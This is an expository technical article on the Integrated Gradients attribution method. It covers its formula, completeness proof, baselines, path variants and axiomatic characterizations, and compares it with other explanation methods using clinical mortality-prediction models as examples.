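# Integrated Gradients: how it attributes a neural network's predictions, and how faithfulness scores compare it with other methods

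## Attribution methods and clinical prediction models

Integrated Gradients is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It assigns each input feature an attribution, a number that measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction. It computes these attributions by adding up gradients along a path from an "uninformative" reference input to the real one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017, and researchers now apply it to image classifiers, language models and models that predict hospital patients' outcomes.

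Integrated Gradients is one of many attribution methods, and these methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the features in the same order. Anyone who wants to know why a model flagged a patient therefore needs a reason to choose one method over another.

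### Networks and gradients

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x). For a yes-or-no question, that number is a probability. Training fixes the network's internal weights, and everything below concerns the resulting function.

The gradient describes how f changes near one input. For feature i, it is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes per unit of xᵢ with the other features fixed. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death as 0.30, and the gradient for creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) is 0.05 per mg/dL. Raising creatinine by 0.1 mg/dL would then raise the predicted risk by about 0.005. The effect of raising it by 3 mg/dL can't be reliably predicted from the gradient, which is accurate only near the original input.

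Gradients take little computation because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the derivatives for all d features in one backward pass. Most of the methods below either rely on this efficiency or need much more computation.

### Predicting death in hospital

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's stored history of diagnoses, drugs, procedures, tests and notes. A clinical prediction model takes such a record and returns the probability of some outcome. In-hospital mortality, the chance that the patient dies before discharge, is among the most common. Here is an invented record of the kind such a model takes in:

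| Visit | Days since last visit | Diagnosis codes | Laboratory values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 250.00 type 2 diabetes; 401.9 hypertension | creatinine 1.1 mg/dL |
| 2 | 212 | 486 pneumonia | creatinine 1.3 mg/dL; lactate 1.4 mmol/L |
| 3 | 35 | 584.9 acute kidney failure; 918.1 superficial injury of the cornea | creatinine 3.2 mg/dL; lactate 4.1 mmol/L |

The codes come from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). They are labels, and 584.9 is not "more" than 401.9 in any useful sense, so a network first replaces each code with an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents it. Laboratory values are already numbers. The network can also take the time between visits as input.

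In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used records like this from 137,778 patients to train StageNet (a recurrent network, which processes the visits in order), a Transformer (which relates all entries to one another through attention) and a hybrid of the two to predict mortality. Other models use less information, such as the one in *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients*, which takes only diagnosis codes, age, gender and the number of intensive-care admissions.

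Both studies draw on MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a family of public datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III appeared in 2015 and covers more than 40,000 patients. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which holds admissions from 2008 to 2019. Version 2.2 contains 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients. Only 2.1% of these hospital stays ended in death, compared with 11.6% of stays in intensive care. The current release, version 3.1, has about 546,000 hospitalisations, according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying clinical data through language models.

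*PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports about five million diagnosis codes and 124 million laboratory events in version 2.2 of the dataset. Laboratory values come from specimens, while diagnosis codes come from the billing process. Johnson and colleagues explain that trained professionals assign the codes after reading the signed notes, up to 39 for one stay.

Suppose a model gives the invented patient a 0.30 risk of dying during the third visit. An attribution method assigns each entry in the record a number for how much it moved this prediction, perhaps +0.11 for the creatinine of 3.2 and −0.04 for the corneal injury. These numbers describe the model and do not show that lowering the creatinine would save the patient. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

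### The rival methods

A toy model with output min(1, x₁ + x₂) helps to distinguish the methods. Each feature is 1 if some alarming finding is present and 0 if not. Either finding alone raises the output to its maximum, and the patient in this example has both. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this form to illustrate saturation, and a surprising number of methods fail on it.

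The plain gradient method uses ∂f/∂xᵢ as the attribution for input xᵢ. Simonyan and colleagues used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) to map the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. Each map requires a single backward pass. On the toy model, the method gives both findings an attribution of zero, because the output is at its ceiling and a small change in either finding doesn't affect it.

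Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which takes the size and sign of the input into account with almost no extra computation. It still gives both features zero here. Its attributions can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes 10, then rises one for one with the input. Just past 10, the output is barely above 0, but input times gradient assigns the feature slightly more than 10.

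DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses a finite change in the input instead of an infinitesimal one. It runs the network on the real input and on a reference input, compares every unit's activation in the two runs, and passes the differences back layer by layer, so that the attributions sum to the total change in output. With a reference of (0, 0), each finding in the toy model gets an attribution of one half. After computing both sets of activations, DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

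Other methods don't use gradients and only need to run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion, the simplest, replaces one feature at a time, runs the model again, and records how much the output changes. It needs one run per feature, so a record with a thousand entries takes a thousand runs. It also fails on the toy model, because when either finding is replaced, the other keeps the output at 1.

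LIME alters many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, draw random variants of the input with some features switched off, run the model on each, and fit a simple linear model to its predictions, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. The computing time is the number of variants times the time per prediction. In their tests, 5,000 variants took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

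Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. In the toy model, whichever finding is added first gets all the credit, so each finding's average is one half. An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), showed that a LIME-style regression with one particular set of weights recovers the Shapley values, so a sample of subsets can be used to approximate them.

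Sampling is still slow. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 of their mortality predictions would take 64 hours with LIME, using only 200 variants per prediction, and 300 hours with Kernel SHAP. That is roughly two seconds per patient with LIME and eight with Kernel SHAP, which is fast enough at the bedside but slow for an audit of all a hospital's patients.

The remaining methods use the structure of Transformers. In a Transformer, each entry gathers information from the others, and attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, set how much it takes from each. Raw attention uses the last layer's weights as attributions. This requires no extra computation, but the weights are the same whether one is explaining a prediction of death or of survival. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call the practice "myopic"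 because it ignores the information being weighted and most of the rest of the network.

Their remedy is to use the gradient again. The version in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, discards negative products, and averages over the layer's parallel sets of weights ("heads") to give a matrix Ā. A relevance matrix R starts as the identity, so that each entry is relevant only to itself, and each layer updates it to R + ĀR. Clinical papers often call this method "Chefer". It needs one forward and one backward pass, and Fan and colleagues found it about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for clinical models, offers it for medical codes. The scores there are never negative,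 so they cannot show that an entry lowered the predicted risk.

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) addresses saturation inside attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three positions with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. If either of the first two is removed, its weight moves to the other, which has the same value, so the output does not change. Gradients are therefore near zero for positions that matter a good deal. During the backward pass, GIM flattens the attention weights, which approximates changing several positions at once. It also treats the network's normalisation factors as constants and corrects a double count where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. GIM takes about as much computation as an ordinary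 gradient. Edin and colleagues built it for large language models, but PyHealth adapts it to StageNet and clinical Transformers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relies on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A doctor who compares the many attribution methods and picks the one whose output makes the most sense is judging plausibility, not faithfulness.

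In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three standard models to predict in-hospital death in MIMIC-IV from ICD billing codes alone. Given a random patient who died and a random survivor, each model ranked the one who died as the higher risk at least 97% of the time. In one model, an ensemble of decision trees, superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important feature.

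A scratched cornea has almost nothing to do with whether a patient survives a hospital stay. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that the code may reflect how clinicians document care, since they record minor complaints when the patient is stable enough for these to be worth noting. If so, the model is using a record-keeping pattern as a sign of low risk.

Their ranking covers the whole model, but the same thing can happen in a single prediction. If the model lowers its risk estimate for the invented patient, who has failing kidneys and a lactate of 4.1, because of code 918.1, a faithful attribution gives the corneal injury a sizeable negative score. A clinician would rightly find this medically absurd, but the attribution describes the model correctly. An attribution that emphasized creatinine instead would look far more sensible, but it would hide a fault that an audit should find. Jacovi and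 Goldberg, discussing a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending, think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Agreement between a model's attributions and doctors' judgment doesn't guarantee a good model either. Ramadan and colleagues found that the codes for brain death and palliative care were also among the strongest predictors, and no doctor would object to an attribution that ranked them highest. But coders finalise these entries only after discharge, so a model that relies on them is useless on the ward, where it would have to predict the death before anyone had coded it. Of 92 published MIMIC studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs.

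Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Researchers have to measure this indirectly, for instance by deleting the entries that a method ranks highest and seeing how the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model.

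## How Integrated Gradients computes an attribution

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate the method with a network of one variable, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so F(x) equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient method assigns x an attribution of 0, even though F rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2.

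The output rises only between 0 and 1, so the slope at x = 2 does not reflect the increase. Integrated Gradients includes the increase by using the slopes all the way from 0 to 2.

### The formula

Let x be the real input and x′ the reference input, which most papers call the baseline. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is the point a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the reference to the input. All features move together, so at α = 0.3 each has covered 30% of its distance. Because α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of feature i's partial derivative along that line. The attribution is the feature's change from reference to input, multiplied by its average effect per unit along the line.

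In the example, F has slope 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and slope 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in F.

The model with two alarming findings, min(1, x₁ + x₂), works the same way. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output reaches its maximum of 1 at the halfway point. Both slopes are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each finding gets an attribution of one half, as it does with DeepLIFT and Shapley values. However, the method has to run the model on inputs such as (0.3, 0.3), which no real patient would have, because a finding is either present or absent.

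### Dividing an interaction

Suppose F = x₁ · x₂, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). F is 0 if either feature is 0. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α along the path. The average of α from 0 to 1 is ½, and x₁ changes by 1, so x₁ gets an attribution of ½. By symmetry, x₂ also gets ½.

The even split doesn't depend on the features' sizes. At (1, 3), the product is 3 and each feature gets 1.5. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that the split of an interaction term depends on the features' exponents. For x₁² · x₂, x₁ gets two thirds and x₂ gets one third.

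These attributions don't show whether the features interact. The product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 both give each feature ½ at (1, 1), but setting one feature to 0 reduces the product to 0 and only halves the average. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features.

### Why the attributions add up

In each example the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). This property, completeness, holds in general, and the proof takes three lines. Write g(α) for the model's output at fraction α of the path, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

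g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. On the right, each term of the sum becomes the attribution of one feature:

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, applied to the straight line from the reference input to the actual input. It still holds for a ReLU network when the path crosses the network's kinks at isolated points, since single points don't affect an integral. If a model predicts a 0.30 risk of death for a patient and 0.02 for the reference input, the attributions sum to 0.28. Completeness doesn't determine how that total is split among the features.

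### The calculation in practice

For most networks nobody can write down the integral exactly, so software replaces it with a sum over m points:

1. Choose the output F to explain, a reference input x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the intermediate input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the network on each intermediate input and backpropagate to get the gradient with respect to every feature.
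4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

Integrated Gradients with m steps takes m gradient calls, each a forward and a backward pass, plus one forward pass on the reference. Unlike in occlusion, the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of features, so 50 steps take 50 gradient calls even for a record with a thousand entries. The intermediate inputs are independent of one another, so a graphics processor can handle many of them in parallel. With a single step and an all-zero reference, the procedure reduces to input times gradient.

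Step 2 takes the right-hand end of each interval. In the opening example with m = 5, the points are x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Their slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 50 steps it is 0.96 (counting the slope at the kink as 0). The shortfall from F(x) − F(x′) = 1 measures the error, and a user can compute it without knowing the exact attribution.

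Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove that the gap in the total equals the numerical integration error. With several features, this is only the net error, because errors in individual attributions can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂², again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1, but five steps give 1.2 and −1.2. The total is correctly 0, although both attributions are 20% too large in magnitude. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that m is large enough, though a big one does mean it is too small. It also helps to check whether the attributions themselves settle as m grows.

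The number of steps needed depends on how sharply the gradient changes along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies the method to language models, used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

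*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of a sum that evaluates the gradient at the left-hand end of each interval. Each interval contributes at most about half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the interval's width. With equal intervals, doubling their number roughly halves the bound. The paper proposes spacing the points unevenly to minimise the bound.

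The smooth saturating function F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), from Sarpong and Commey, rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. Fifty right-hand steps give an attribution of 0.944 and a hundred give 0.969, so doubling the steps roughly halves the error. Switching to the trapezoid rule, which averages the slopes at both ends of each interval, helps far more than adding steps, giving 1.014 with only 11 points.

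Feng and colleagues changed the network itself. They built a graph network from polynomial operations, without ReLU, so that the gradient along the path is a polynomial of known degree, at most 15 in their four-block version. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the points at which to evaluate the gradient, integrates such a polynomial exactly with eight points. In their tests, eight points reduced the gap to rounding error. On five datasets, the polynomial network's accuracy was at most one percentage point below the ordinary version's. The guarantee doesn't apply to standard networks, so most users still have to choose m by trial.

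### Probability or logit

A model that answers a yes-or-no question computes an unbounded number, the logit z, then converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Either can serve as F. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1, while Feng and colleagues explain the logit because the conversion to a probability isn't a polynomial. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes attribution methods for generally not distinguishing clearly between the logit and the probability.

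Attributions of the predicted probability p sum to a difference in probability, while attributions of the logit z sum to a difference in log-odds. The choice between them also changes how much weight each part of the path receives, because the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so attributions of the probability come mostly from the part of the path where p is near 0.5.

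In logistic regression this makes no difference to the ranking. For any model that applies a function H to a weighted sum w·x, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give the attribution in closed form:

IGᵢ(x) = [H(w·x) − H(w·x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / w·(x − x′)

H appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every feature, so each feature's share of the total is the same for the probability as for the logit.

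In a deeper network, the logit and the probability can rank features differently. Suppose two features increase together from 0 to 1, and the logit starts at −4. The first feature steadily raises the logit by a total of 5 as it goes from 0 to ½, then has no further effect. The second has no effect below ½, then raises the logit by 6. The logit attributions are therefore 5 and 6, so the second feature ranks higher. The first feature takes the probability from 0.02 to 0.73 and the second takes it from 0.73 to 0.999, so the probability attributions are 0.71 and 0.27, and the first feature ranks higher. Each ranking is correct for the output it explains, so readers can't interpret a paper's ranking unless the paper states which output it used.

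The logit has a further weakness when there are several classes. Softmax, which replaces the sigmoid in that case, depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the logits' gradients. As *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out, two training runs could produce models with identical outputs and very different logit-based explanations. A single sigmoid output avoids this problem because the probability determines the logit.

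### The reference input

Every attribution explains the gap between two predictions, so the reference input is part of the question. The product model x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) makes this plain:

| Reference input | Output there | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The model, the input and the total are the same in every row. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so it receives the entire attribution. With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ decreases along the path to the input, which offsets part of the increase from x₂, so x₁ receives a negative attribution.

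Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose prediction is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the prediction itself. They add that the reference should carry no signal. If it were a doctored photograph of a microscope that scored zero for "elephant", the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. They use a black picture for images and an all-zero embedding for text. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a competing view that "no information" means the model's output is as uncertain as possible. For a yes-or-no model, that would be a probability of 0.5 rather than one near zero.

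With an all-black baseline image, any pixel that is also black in the input gets an attribution of 0, however steep the gradient, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a correctly classified killer whale whose black parts receive no attribution. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

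They describe the same trap in medical data. Suppose that a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's record shows a value of 0. With an all-zero reference, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, although a real level of 0 would be fatal. A reference made of typical values avoids this absurdity but hides something else: a feature at its typical value gets nothing, even if the model's low risk estimate depends on that value being normal. (For diagnosis codes, the reference has to be an embedding.)

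Sturmfels and colleagues try several other reference images, find a fault in each, and don't name a best choice. The image farthest from the input still contains a lot of information about the input. With a blurred copy, pixels that resemble their neighbours receive little attribution. Random noise will match some of the input's pixels by chance.

A reference that works well on one kind of data can be the worse choice on another. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well attributions separate the pixels that human annotators had marked from all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On everyday photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.655 with a black reference and 0.689 with an average over two random ones. On retinal photographs, it scored 0.833 with black and 0.791 with random. These scores measure agreement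 with people, not faithfulness.

Sometimes a user wants an informative reference. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which covers forecasts at banks, uses the inputs of an earlier run as the reference, so that the attributions explain why the forecast changed. A hospital could use a patient's previous laboratory values in the same way.

### Averaging over references

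*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced expected gradients, which replaces the single reference with a whole dataset. In principle, it computes Integrated Gradients with each training example as the reference and averages the results. In practice, it draws a random training example x′ and a random fraction α between 0 and 1, computes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ with the gradient taken a fraction α of the way from x′ to the input x, and averages over many draws.

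The attributions now sum to F(x) minus the average prediction over the references. For a model of in-hospital death, they divide up the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average patient's. If 2% of stays end in death and the model is well calibrated, the average prediction is about 0.02, so the attributions for a prediction of 0.30 sum to about 0.28.

Black pixels can now receive credit, because most references aren't black at that position. However, in a linear model, expected gradients gives feature i its weight times the difference between xᵢ and the feature's average, so a feature with an average value still gets zero. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes the method for weighting all references equally, even if some are irrelevant to the input, and proposes weights that depend on the input.

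Averaging over several references also adds sampling noise. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, the total converges more slowly than with one reference. The gain looks modest. Erion and colleagues' method beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 tests with synthetic data, but typically by a few percent, for example 3.73 against 3.67.

### Changing the path

The derivation of completeness works for any smooth path between the two inputs, so every path gives the same total, but the path can change how that total is divided among the features. For x₁ · x₂, suppose the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The output stays at 0 while x₁ changes, because x₂ is still 0, and rises to 1 while x₂ changes, so x₂ gets the full attribution of 1. Reversing the order gives it all to x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats interchangeable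 features equally.

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that the straight-line path causes much of the speckle in image attributions. In one of their examples, the output barely changes over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradients for individual pixels stay large there. The contributions from these gradients cancel in the total but can leave sizeable attributions on background pixels. Explaining the probability instead of the logit can reduce this effect, since p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to 1. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues note in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) that this doesn't always help, because an output can also level off at a lower probability.

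Guided Integrated Gradients, an alternative by Kapishnikov and colleagues, changes the path to avoid steep regions. At each step it computes the gradient and looks at the features that haven't reached their final values. It moves only the 10% of these with the smallest absolute derivatives towards those values. Completeness still holds, and the number of gradient calls is similar, but each step depends on the gradient from the one before, so the steps for a single input can't run in parallel.

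A bent path can also stray far from both the reference and the input, into regions where the model's output means little. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by making the path pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line. On the everyday photographs, the unanchored version raised agreement with the annotators from 0.655 to 0.712. On the retinal photographs, it cut agreement from 0.833 to 0.619. The method beat the straight line on the retinal photographs only with anchors, reaching 0.863 with 20 of them.

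## What the mathematical proofs establish

Sundararajan and colleagues defended Integrated Gradients with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution method ought to have, because they could not think of an empirical test that separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from side effects of altering the data. For example, if a network's score drops after someone scrambles the top-ranked pixels, the ranking may be good, or the score may have dropped because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every model of a stated kind. But its value depends on whether the axioms are reasonable, and the 2017 proof that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind turned out to be wrong.

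### Four axioms and the methods that break them

Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the reference in only one feature and the two predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail on 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the saturating function from the previous section, because the function is flat at x = 2. LIME can fail on it too, if all its variants land on the flat part. Integrated Gradients passes because it gives unchanged features 0, so by completeness the changed feature gets the whole difference in predictions. A companion axiom, dummy, requires that a feature the function ignores gets 0.

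Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of such networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1) both output 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both output 0. Yet the basic form of DeepLIFT gives x₁ and x₂ different attributions in the two networks:

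| Method | Attributions in f | Attributions in g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

In f, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, and the ReLU outputs zero for the lower half of that range. DeepLIFT therefore halves the two contributions of 3 and −1. In g, the inner ReLU removes the first unit of x₁ before x₂ enters, so only x₁'s contribution shrinks. Gradients avoid this discrepancy because the chain rule gives the same derivative however one splits the function into steps.

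Sundararajan and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's failure to the chain rule not holding for finite differences. The rule does hold along a single chain of units, where the ratios of differences cancel, but it fails when a unit combines several inputs, as nearly every unit in a real network does.

The axiom is attractive because two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function. But attributions that satisfy it depend only on that function, so they can't show the internal steps by which a network gets from a lactate value to a risk estimate.

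Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. A hospital that averages two risk models could then average their attributions. Guided Integrated Gradients, Kapishnikov and colleagues' variant that avoids steep regions, breaks linearity because its path depends on the model. For x₁x₂, its path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) moves both features together and gives each ½. For 0.1x₁ alone, x₁ gets 0.1. By linearity, x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁ should give 0.6 and 0.5, as Integrated Gradients does. But the added term makes the gradient for x₂ the smaller one at (0, 0), so the unanchored guided path moves x₂ to 1 first, while the output stays at 0. Then x₁ moves and gets the entire 1.1.

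Symmetry preservation requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast approximation that applies Shapley values layer by layer, fails this requirement on x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1). If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then by x₃, Deep SHAP gives half to x₃ and a quarter each to x₁ and x₂, because it splits the credit equally between x₃ and the product x₁x₂. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the half instead, so Deep SHAP also breaks implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients gives each feature a third in both cases.

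### The uniqueness argument of 2017

Passing these tests doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that can. To argue that it is, Sundararajan and colleagues drew on the economics of cost sharing. Suppose several hospital departments share a laboratory, and F(x) is the cost of meeting their demands x₁, …, x_d. In 1974 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing such a bill by scaling all the demands up together from zero and charging each department its demand times its average marginal cost along the way. This is the same calculation as Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero.

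A path method integrates gradients along some path from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004, and conclude that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. They then argue that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

The function x₁x₂ illustrates the second step. If a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is plotted in the unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. A path that bulges to one side of the diagonal therefore gives one feature a larger attribution. If the path bulges to both sides and the two areas are equal, one can choose another symmetric function that varies only along one of the bulges, which makes the attributions unequal.

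### What uniqueness actually needs

The picture applies only when both features start at the same value and end at the same value. Symmetry preservation puts no condition on any other case, as Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. They constructed a path that is straight when the values match and curved when they don't. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), the path is x₁ = t² and x₂ = t + t², for t from 0 to 1. For the function x₁x₂, it attributes 7/6 to x₁ and 5/6 to x₂, while the straight line attributes 1 to each. This path method always preserves symmetry, so Integrated Gradients isn't the only one that does. Lerma and Lucas call the example artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

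In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced a deeper flaw in the first step to the difference between cost-sharing problems and neural networks. Friedman's theorem assumes that cost never falls when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature's value rises, and attributions must sometimes be negative. Without those assumptions, paths that double back are allowed.

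Take x₁x₂ again, and let the path go once around the unit square before it finishes:

1. x₁ rises to 1, then x₂ rises to 1.
2. x₁ falls back to 0, then x₂ falls back to 0.
3. x₁ rises to 1 again, then x₂ rises to 1 again.

In the first stage, x₂ is credited with 1. In the second, x₁ falls while x₂ is still at 1, so x₁ is credited with −1. In the third, x₂ is credited with another 1. The attributions are therefore −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which sum correctly to 1. Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance all hold, but a negative score for x₁ is absurd because raising x₁ never lowers the output.

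Lundstrom and colleagues rule such paths out with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its reference value towards its actual value never lowers the output, no attribution may be negative. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. This family is still large and includes Shapley values.

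*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) narrows the family to one method. The first characterization adds affine scale invariance, which requires that a change of units not change the attributions. Creatinine, for example, must get the same score in mg/dL as in µmol/L. This rules out the curve from Lerma and Lucas. Changing the units of x₂ can turn the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) into a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where symmetry requires a straight line. Rescaling keeps a straight line straight, so the original path must be straight too.

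They prove four such results, each with its own assumptions:

| Assumptions that single out Integrated Gradients | Models covered |
|---|---|
| One monotone path; symmetry preservation; affine scale invariance | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Completeness; linearity; affine scale invariance; non-decreasing positivity; proportionality | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Completeness; linearity; dummy; symmetric monotonicity | Analytic functions; also ReLU networks if one adds non-decreasing positivity |
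| Credit in a product of powers follows the exponents; attributions of Taylor approximations converge to those of the function | Analytic functions |

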